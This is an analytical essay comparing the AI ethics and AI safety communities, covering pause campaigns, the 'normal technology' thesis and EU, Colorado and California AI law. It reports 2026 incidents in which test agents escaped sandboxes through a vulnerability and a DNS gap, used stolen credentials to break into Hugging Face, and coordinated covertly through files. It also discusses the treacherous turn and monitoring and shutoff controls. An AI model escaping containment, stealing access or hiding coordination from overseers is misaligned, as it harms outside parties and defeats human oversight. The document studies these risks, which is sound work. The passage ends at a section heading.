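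The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replied that this confuses facts with values, since an AI could know what people call wrong and have no motive to care.

That reply is sound, but it shows only that alien goals are possible. Häggström adds that very few of all possible goals put human welfare first, but developers do not pick goals at random. They train models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, so it is reasonable to expect the models' goals to be closer to human values than randomly chosen goals would be.

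The failures of 2026 offer some support to both sides. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took harmful, unrequested actions, both companies partly blamed reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the research group Redwood Research described OpenAI's agents as seeking a high score and did not find a longer-term scheme. Anthropic found that its model, Mythos 5, kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. So training does produce aims that developers did not intend. Seeking a high score is far from a hidden plan to take over, but it was enough to make the agents break into another company.

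### Does any method assure that the goals match?

In 2024 Häggström wrote that no convincing plan for alignment existed. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, similarly stated that at the current level of research the company could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI therefore depends mainly on containment and monitoring while training a model.

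Testing can fail to reveal that an AI's goals differ from its developers', because such an AI has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A Google DeepMind employee who signs as Xerxes wrote, in a comment collected by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

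An engineer might answer that no industry waits until it is certain its products are safe. Aircraft makers build, test, repair and add backup systems, and they could not have learned to make safe jets by studying gliders. If alignment researchers need powerful models to study, a halt would also stop the research that is supposed to make it safe to resume development.

Safety campaigners have two replies. First, trial and error works when people survive the errors, and campaigners fear a first serious failure that nobody can reverse. Second, a limit on the largest training runs leaves smaller ones available for study. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run while using smaller-scale training to examine how models behaved. It is uncertain how much smaller models reveal about larger ones, and a long pause would be much less useful if they reveal very little.

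Progress in AI may have made a short pause more valuable. One commenter quoted by thezvi used to think delay was pointless, because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. The commenter now sees AI agents greatly speeding up the best alignment researchers, and thinks six extra months could decide the outcome.

### Can the danger arise before release?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it through a previously unknown vulnerability and then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the models were trying to get the answers to the test. One of them was a research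 prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

日本時事新聞 reported that the agents, which OpenAI had separated from one another, cooperated by leaving messages for one another as files in an internal service for fetching software packages. Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

A sceptic can call this a laboratory accident, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards. The lesson might then be to build better test environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported similar circumstances at Anthropic, whose models were running without their normal cyber safeguards. In one case, a configuration mistake had given an outside firm's test environment internet access.

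OpenAI did rebuild its laboratory, which then detected a smaller escape but did not prevent it. On 20 September an agent that was training on a search task, not taking a hacking test, found a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that.

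OpenAI's reasons for strict controls on research show how a model can be more dangerous in the laboratory than after release. Models in research have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them at a scale customers never see, and the company once put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

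### Why limit development rather than release?

If the harm can happen during training and testing, a rule that takes effect at release comes too late. OpenAI had accepted this in principle well before the accidents. Its 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

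The hardest objection is that a company that stops alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, and a country that stops alone may lose ground to China. It is also difficult to check whether companies follow rules on development, since training happens inside private data centres. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

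Supporters answer that this is a reason to coordinate. Nolan reports that some experts want something like nuclear arms control, with each side able to verify that the other keeps to the same limits. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. In the same week that Trump refused to slow AI development, the two countries agreed to share information on AI dangers, which is useful but far from a limit on training. The argument supports a limit that all the leading developers obey much better than one that only a single company or country obeys.

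### What the campaigns demanded

The best-known campaigns have asked for quite different things.

| Campaign | What it asked for | For how long | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories, or governments if they failed to |
| PauseAI, from May 2023 | A stop to training the most powerful general AI systems | Until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | Governments, through an international agency |
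| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Not specified |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | No slowdown requested yet | The US government, with other countries |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the pause letter a week after GPT-4 came out. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. In the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, they asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and take over jobs that people find fulfilling. They proposed independent audits before training, government tracking of large pools of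 computing power, and public money for safety research. The institute suggested judging whether a system was too powerful by how much computation was used to train it, an idea that lawmakers later took up.

No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and several ethics researchers objected that it drew attention away from present harms. Yudkowsky thought the letter was far too weak and wanted an indefinite halt, because alignment might take decades to solve. That May, the heads of several leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't commit them to any action.

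Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur who had become worried about AI after reading *Superintelligence*, set aside a job as a chief executive to found PauseAI in Utrecht. The group first demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later it held protests in thirteen countries. It wants an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It proposes that developers be allowed to train a general AI system only if its safety can be guaranteed, and to deploy it only after showing that it has no dangerous capabilities. No method yet provides such a guarantee, so the pause, which is described as temporary, could last for a long time.

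The 2025 statement had a narrower target, superintelligence, which means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Under such a ban, a company could keep training better models as long as the models stayed below that level, though the statement included no way to tell whether they had. It attracted a broad coalition of signatories. Turning Point USA, a conservative activist group, counted more than 29,000, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

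In Pacing the Frontier, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They made the request on 28 July 2026, a week or so after news of the Hugging Face break-in. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers may build AI above a set level of capability.

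The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list saved that day shows that 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total reached 1,224 by the next day and later passed 1,300. An early count quoted by thezvi found 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of the staff each company had on LinkedIn. Many of the most senior staff signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Amodei and two other signatories, Chris Olah and John Schulman, had written *Concrete Problems* with three colleagues ten years earlier.

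The statement's modest request helps explain why so many people signed it. Someone could sign without believing that development should slow now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was much too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

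Even so, the letter changed who was calling for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted that a cause once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres now had the support of laboratory founders and chief scientists. In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked for more than tools for later use. In a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development.

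### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it suspended research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI announced this on 18 August but didn't say when the two weeks had begun. Condon dates the halt to July. Besides the break-in, OpenAI was worried by early evidence that Astra, a coming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

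The second pause followed the DNS escape. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers of its network, 日本時事新聞 reported. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI now runs frontier training without an internet connection, and a central control system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

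These pauses show that a leading company can halt training for safety reasons and survive commercially, which people who called slowing down impossible had doubted. OpenAI reported that the pauses came at great cost and delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence that a long or general pause could work. Each lasted about two weeks, covered only part of the company's work, and ended when OpenAI chose to end it. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, and Axios reported that it had resumed most of the work under new safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Both companies were reportedly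 preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so they had commercial reasons to look careful and to keep going.

### Does a pause leave existing systems untouched?

If every laboratory had obeyed the 2023 letter, courts could still have used COMPAS and welfare agencies could still have scored claimants for fraud, because a limit on frontier training would not affect those older tools. GPT-4 would also have stayed on sale.

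A pause might even increase the use of existing models. Adoption and sales would rise if effort shifted from capabilities to safety, according to thezvi, who counted this as a benefit. An ethics campaigner trying to keep AI out of welfare offices could see it as a harm.

Safety campaigners can answer that they are trying to prevent a different harm, and that a policy can be worthwhile without addressing every harm. A halt could also give regulators and auditors time to catch up with models that companies have already released, if governments used the time that way. Any model that a halt prevented from being built also could not be used later in a benefit office or a weapons system.

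The objection holds against anyone who offers a pause as a complete policy. Existing models can break into companies, and stopping the next training run does nothing about them. PauseAI recognises this and proposes a condition on deployment as well as one on training.

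## Is the stage of intervention what really divides them?

The simple account of the divide is that the ethics community opposes the adoption of AI in sensitive areas and the safety community opposes its development. This fits the best-known demand on each side, a ban on risk profiling and a pause in frontier training. It does not fit PauseAI's condition on deployment or Amnesty International's proposed ban on chatbots built from unlawfully scraped data. Even where the account fits, the reason could be some deeper disagreement that leads each community to focus on a different stage.

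People who study the divide have suggested that the two sides disagree more deeply about how far ahead to look, how likely people are to lose control of AI, whose interests come first, and what sort of thing AI is.

### Near term and long term

Many writers have said that ethics researchers study near-term problems and safety researchers study long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these two terms run together four separate choices about what to study:

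- Capabilities: today's AI systems, or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: effects on society now, or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: problems that researchers understand fairly well, or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: harms of every size, or mainly the very large ones.

Each choice is a matter of degree, and people can combine them in many ways. A welfare-scoring tool may use very old technology, but the inequality it creates could last for generations, so it is near-term by capability and long-term by impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research in roughly that area because they thought others had neglected it.

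The confusion has led people to rebut claims their opponents never made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Nick Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it would come soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk in advance.

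The terms have become even less useful as forecasts for advanced AI have moved closer. In 2024, Häggström proposed dropping them because it is confusing to call something "long-term" when many experts think it may happen this decade. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that "near-term" is also wrong, because discrimination and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the word can belittle the people it describes by implying that they care about bias only because they are short-sighted.

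The two communities differ more in how certain their harms are than in when those harms would occur. Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. He argued that people cannot work productively on a problem they know so little about, however soon it arrives. The accidents at AI companies in 2026 narrowed the gap in certainty, though they are evidence of agents escaping their test environments, not of AI taking over a society.

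### How likely is loss of control?

Bristow and colleagues consider the division into two opposed camps a caricature, but they think some of the differences are real. Arguably the most basic is over how likely uncontrollable AI agents are. The safety community generally expects such agents to become possible if development continues, while the ethics community considers them very unlikely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues trace several other disagreements to this one, including how urgent the problem is, which regulations are proportionate, and whether the other side is sincere. People who think the danger is imaginary are likely to question the motives of well-paid people who warn about it.

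Häggström also thinks the central issue is whether the risk is real. He quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If Whittaker is right, a halt to frontier training would give up benefits to prevent a danger that doesn't exist.

There is some evidence that beliefs matter more than values in this dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. The models sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values, and then looked for contradictions between guests. On existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and found that in 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true. The contradictions came mainly from forecasts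 and claims about causes.

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the risks of AI are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agreed about what AI could do at the time. They disagree about how fast its capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. By contrast, in arguments about AI companions, guests often disagreed about whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as human connection, which no forecast can settle.

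The study compared optimists with pessimists, though, and someone optimistic about avoiding extinction may be an engineer who has never thought about how AI affects welfare claimants. The guests also left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. The results therefore explain the disagreement over extinction better than why someone chooses to work on the problem of unfair fraud scores.

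### The greatest number or the worst off

Bristow and colleagues think the communities would have different priorities even if they agreed on the probabilities. They describe the safety community's values as mainly utilitarian, because it tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They describe the ethics community's values as prioritarian (giving extra weight to benefits for the worst off) or egalitarian (objecting to inequality itself).

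How much this matters depends on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose loss of control has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. The expected death toll among the eight billion people now alive is then 800 million, and the poorest would die along with everyone else. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worst off, would have ample reason for alarm even without counting future generations.

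Now suppose the chance of extinction is one in a million. The expected death toll falls to 8,000, and a person who cares mostly about people alive today could reasonably put wrongful arrests and false fraud accusations first. A utilitarian who counts trillions of possible future people would still put extinction first. Values therefore divide people most when they think the risk is small but real. Many safety campaigners now think the risk is large and close. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in 2026 warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that warning does not depend on how much future generations count.

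Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because, they argue, there are no comparable past events and no precise model from which to derive a probability. They say this is why forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 10% as a measurement, but a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act on it.

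Some ethics researchers say that privileged people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. This may help explain who joins which community, but it doesn't affect whether the danger exists.

### Is AI a normal technology?

On the remaining account, the two sides disagree about what AI is. The journalist Derek Thompson treats this as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, that AI is a normal technology, leads directly to a view about when to intervene. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces their thesis to a chain of causes. A gain in capability affects society only after many further steps, each of which gives people a chance to intervene, and both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They conclude that society need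 not worry as much about how fast capabilities grow and should put more of its effort into deployment.

One reason they give is that organisations adopt technology slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Even useful inventions take time to bring benefits. Electric power did little to raise factories' productivity for almost forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

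Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. Safety researchers often assume that a capable enough AI will acquire power, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use access limits, audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs to keep capable systems from acquiring power. They expect a badly behaved system to fail long before anyone trusts it with much power. For example, if a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, its developers would redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory.

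Events in 2026 support the thesis fairly well outside the laboratories. In November, for example, Britain's welfare department was still only testing its model for reviewing claims. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) described people's uptake of generative AI that month as so normal that it was boring.

The thesis is weaker inside the laboratories, where a developer can put a model to work without persuading a hospital or a regulator. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that internal use is still deployment. They can also say that OpenAI's agents failed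 in a test, as their thesis predicts, and that the company then stopped and redesigned its systems. But the test harmed Hugging Face, an outside company that had not agreed to take part.

### Does AI that speeds up AI research break the thesis?

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. In a July 2026 conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The two statements are compatible if self-improvement turns out to be gradual, but in the later one Narayanan names a condition under which the framework would fail.

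Evidence on that condition arrived in November. Over 11 weeks, a METR team reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

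Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons for caution, though Salvaggio does not offer a competing estimate.

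The forecaster Ajeya Cotra took the findings much more seriously. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently already passed this threshold. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

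A doubling of speed is not yet the discontinuity that Narayanan described, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to worry less about the speed of development is harder to follow when that speed is changing. Their thesis now describes welfare offices and hospitals, where AI ethics groups campaign, much better than it describes the AI laboratories that safety groups campaign about.

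### Critics who reject both pictures

Not everyone in the ethics community accepts the normal technology thesis. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects predictions of extinction on the grounds that they exaggerate what AI can do and leave people no power to respond. The charge of exaggeration is less convincing in a year when AI models solved research-level mathematics problems. But Watters also objects to the word "normal" because it presents AI as another step in inevitable progress, when companies and armed forces have chosen its direction. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly treats utopian hype and panic about rogue minds as versions of the same bad metaphor.

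A broader version of the account can include these critics. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), traces the quarrel to two theories of knowledge. Functionalists, who are common in the safety community, define an AI system by what it does, so they can test a model by itself and score its abilities. Constructivists, who are common in the ethics community, think nobody can understand a system apart from the people and institutions that make and use it. A functionalist who finds a dangerous ability in a model can therefore object to it before anyone outside the developer has used it, while a constructivist would ask who built it, who will use it and who will be affected.

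### The hard cases

Some of the ethics community's demands concern development, and some of the safety community's concern later stages. The stage of intervention cannot explain these demands, so they are useful for testing the other explanations. The table shows how well each explanation accounts for them.

| Demand or objection | Community and stage | Time horizon | Belief in loss of control | Moral priority | What AI is |
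|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop building ever larger language models | Ethics; development | Partly: the costs begin now, but warming lasts | No | Yes: people who gain little bear the costs | Yes, on the constructivist view |
| Treat data workers fairly | Ethics; development | Yes: the harm is current | No | Yes | Yes, on the constructivist view |
| Limit the damage from data centres | Ethics; development and use | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, on the constructivist view |
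| Test models before release | Safety; deployment | No: misuse could follow within weeks | Partly: misuse needs no rogue AI | Partly: a single misuse could kill many | Yes: the capability itself is the danger |
| Control the use of models inside AI companies | Safety; deployment | No: the models already exist | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Ban autonomous weapons | Both; use | No | Partly | Partly: both moral views can support it | Partly |

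Time horizon is the weakest explanation of what divides the two groups. It explains why ethics researchers care about the people who label training data, who are at work today, but not why safety campaigners, who supposedly think about the distant future, want tests on a model that goes on sale next month. Autonomous weapons fit it especially badly. Prunkl and Whittlestone found them on the usual lists of near-term issues, next to privacy and bias, but the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, has campaigned against them too.

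The belief that humans could lose control of AI explains the rules on internal use very well, but it doesn't explain any of the ethics community's cases. Someone who sees no chance of losing control must have another reason to object to a data centre. The belief also explains only part of the safety community's interest in release, because a novice who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon is fully in control of the chatbot.

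Moral priority explains the ethics cases much better. The question about the Maldives in *Stochastic Parrots*, for example, was about who benefits from large models and who is harmed by them. Bristow and colleagues count environmental damage and the mistreatment of workers among the ethics community's typical concerns. Häggström lists the energy that AI consumes in use as well as in training, so even the objection to data centres is not only about development. But values alone do not explain why the safety community chose AI. Someone who wanted to help the greatest number of people could work on pandemics instead, and would favour a pause in training only if they also believed that AI was dangerous.

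The account based on what AI is covers the most cases, partly because it is the most flexible. Narayanan and Kapoor's version explains why many people concentrate on deployment, but it gives no reason to object to how companies treat data workers, and it leaves out military AI. Johnson's constructivists can object to both, since they see the workers, the power stations and the armies as parts of the system. An account this flexible is hard to prove wrong, so its good score in the table deserves some suspicion.

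No single explanation of the divide fits everyone. Bristow and colleagues list many further disagreements that cut across the two communities, including whether AI companies have too much power and whether open release of models is dangerous.

### Cause or result?

The safety community's late turn from research to campaigning is the best evidence that the choice of stage mostly follows from expectations about technology. Its members' forecasts changed in 2022 and 2023, and their preferred stage changed too, though nothing suggests that their values did. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor derived their preference for regulating deployment from their view of how technology affects society, and Narayanan has named the development that would undermine that view.

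The ethics community's choice of stage also depends on where it finds people being harmed, whether they are claimants in a welfare system or workers producing training data. *Stochastic Parrots* objected to training on the same principle, because some of the harms already occurred at that stage.

Even when both communities object to development, they object to different things. A frontier model trained on licensed data, with well-paid workers and clean electricity, would meet most of the ethics community's objections to how companies build AI, but the safety community would be as worried as before. A small model trained on stolen data by underpaid workers would trouble the ethics community but not the safety community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the safety community as concerned with control and the ethics community as concerned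 with justice. Both reactions follow from that description, but not from the stage of intervention.

The stage of intervention still helps predict what each community will ask for first, and it matters a great deal once a demand becomes law, because a law has to specify whom it binds and at what stage. People who disagree only about how likely different harms are can then end up on opposite sides of a bill. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two outlooks would work, and they warn that limits on who may build powerful AI would concentrate the market. For example, requiring a licence for frontier training might reduce the number of laboratories that could lose control of a model, but also make every welfare agency dependent on the same few suppliers.

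## What does each kind of rule catch, and what does it miss?

Legislators have written parts of both agendas into law. The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. In the United States, Colorado has regulated the use of AI in decisions about individual people, and California has regulated the largest models. Through these laws, the ethics community has won some bans, and the safety community has won conditions on how companies build and release models. None of the laws stops anyone from training a more powerful model.

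### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, with rules that depended on how much risk an AI system posed. The EU's member governments and Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The Act bans a short list of uses. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, though they may use software to support a judgement based on facts linking the person to a crime. The list also includes live face recognition by police, with exceptions. These bans are much narrower than the ban on risk profiling that Amnesty International wants.

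A longer list names high-risk uses in eight fields, including hiring, education, migration and public benefits. The Act allows these uses, but the system's maker must manage its risks, check its data and make it possible for people to oversee it. The list includes software that helps decide who receives benefits or must pay them back.

General-purpose models have no fixed use, so the chapter on them relies partly on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the EU's threshold as 10²⁵ operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and a cluster of computers performing a billion billion of them every second would need almost four months to reach that total. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for dangerous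 behaviour, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model just as capable.

In June 2026 the Parliament and the member governments approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that postponed the rules on high-risk uses. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Jordan Mills, 2026) lists most of the dates that now apply.

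| Part of the Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Banned uses | Since February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the EU's AI Office since August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and benefits | From December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2028, instead of August 2027 |

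Frontier developers therefore already face a regulator with powers under the Act, while a welfare agency that uses a fraud score has another year before its main duties begin. The amendment weakened some limits on use, but it also widened the restrictions on sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented, as the public policy scholar Philip Haynes notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Critics who think the Act demands too much also object to the amendment. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they postponed heavy duties on high-risk systems instead of fixing them.

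### Colorado and California

Colorado's legislature passed its law in 2024 and has since changed it, first by postponing its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text covered "consequential decisions", which significantly affect whether or on what terms someone gets a job, a loan, a home, schooling, insurance, health care, legal help or an essential government service. If an AI system was a substantial factor in such a decision, whoever used the system had to tell the person affected. If the decision went against them, that person was also entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

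The 2024 text covered models only when somebody used them for one of the listed decisions, regardless of size, so it could cover a model small enough to run on a phone and miss the most powerful model in the world.

By contrast, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

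SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the means to check what the companies claim. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues think California will still have to deal with AI that fully automates AI research.

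SB 53 does nothing for a claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud score, but the 2024 text of Colorado's law would let them ask for reasons and appeal. Colorado's law would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, because nobody had used those models to decide anything about a consumer.

### Three systems under three rules

Lawmakers can define what a rule covers by use, by training computation or by tested capability. The EU's lists are based on use, while the EU and California thresholds are based on training computation. The Trump administration's August 2026 framework is based on tested capability. It asks developers to submit certain models to the government before release if the models show state-of-the-art hacking skills (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

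We can apply each kind of rule to three systems: a simple statistical score for benefit fraud, live face recognition in a street, and a frontier model that only its developer's staff use.

Suppose the agency fits its score to a million past claims, using 20 facts about each claimant. With an ordinary regression, each pass through the data takes about 400 million multiplications (20 × 20 × 1,000,000) and as many additions. Ten passes are usually enough, so the total is close to 10¹⁰ operations. Training a face recognition system takes far more. If it requires 70 billion operations per picture and the developer uses 800 million pictures, the total is about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

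| System | Rule by use (EU lists) | Rule by compute (10²⁵ or 10²⁶) | Rule by tested capability (US framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-fraud score | Covered from December 2027 as a high-risk use, if the score counts as AI | Not covered: a million billion times below the EU threshold | Not covered: it has no hacking skills |
| Live face recognition in a street | Covered: police may use it only in exceptional cases | Not covered: more than 100,000 times below the EU threshold | Not covered: it can only match faces |
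| Frontier model used only by its developer | Mostly not covered: the work is on neither list | Covered by SB 53 if above 10²⁶; mostly not covered in the EU until the model goes on the market | Not covered until the developer plans a release |

No adjustment would make a compute threshold useful against the fraud score, because a threshold low enough to include it would also include much of the routine statistical work that businesses and universities do.

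The first row says "if" because recent legal definitions of AI depend on autonomy and inference, as the law professor Herbosch points out in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*. If officials wrote the scoring rules themselves, such as five points for a missed appointment and three for a new address, the software infers nothing, so the Act does not apply. A regression fitted to past cases is harder to classify. Amnesty International wants its ban to include simple rule-based scoring, and this loophole is a good reason to include it, since a claimant is no better off when an unfair formula is simple.

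The face recognition ban also depends on who uses the system. It applies to police, so a shop that scans its customers would instead face the rules for high-risk uses and data protection law.

The frontier model is the only one of the three that a compute threshold or a hacking test could identify, but two of the three rules mostly miss it because they apply too late. The EU's duties on models begin mainly when a developer puts a model on the market, and the American tests take place before a release.

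### Internal use and the limits on use

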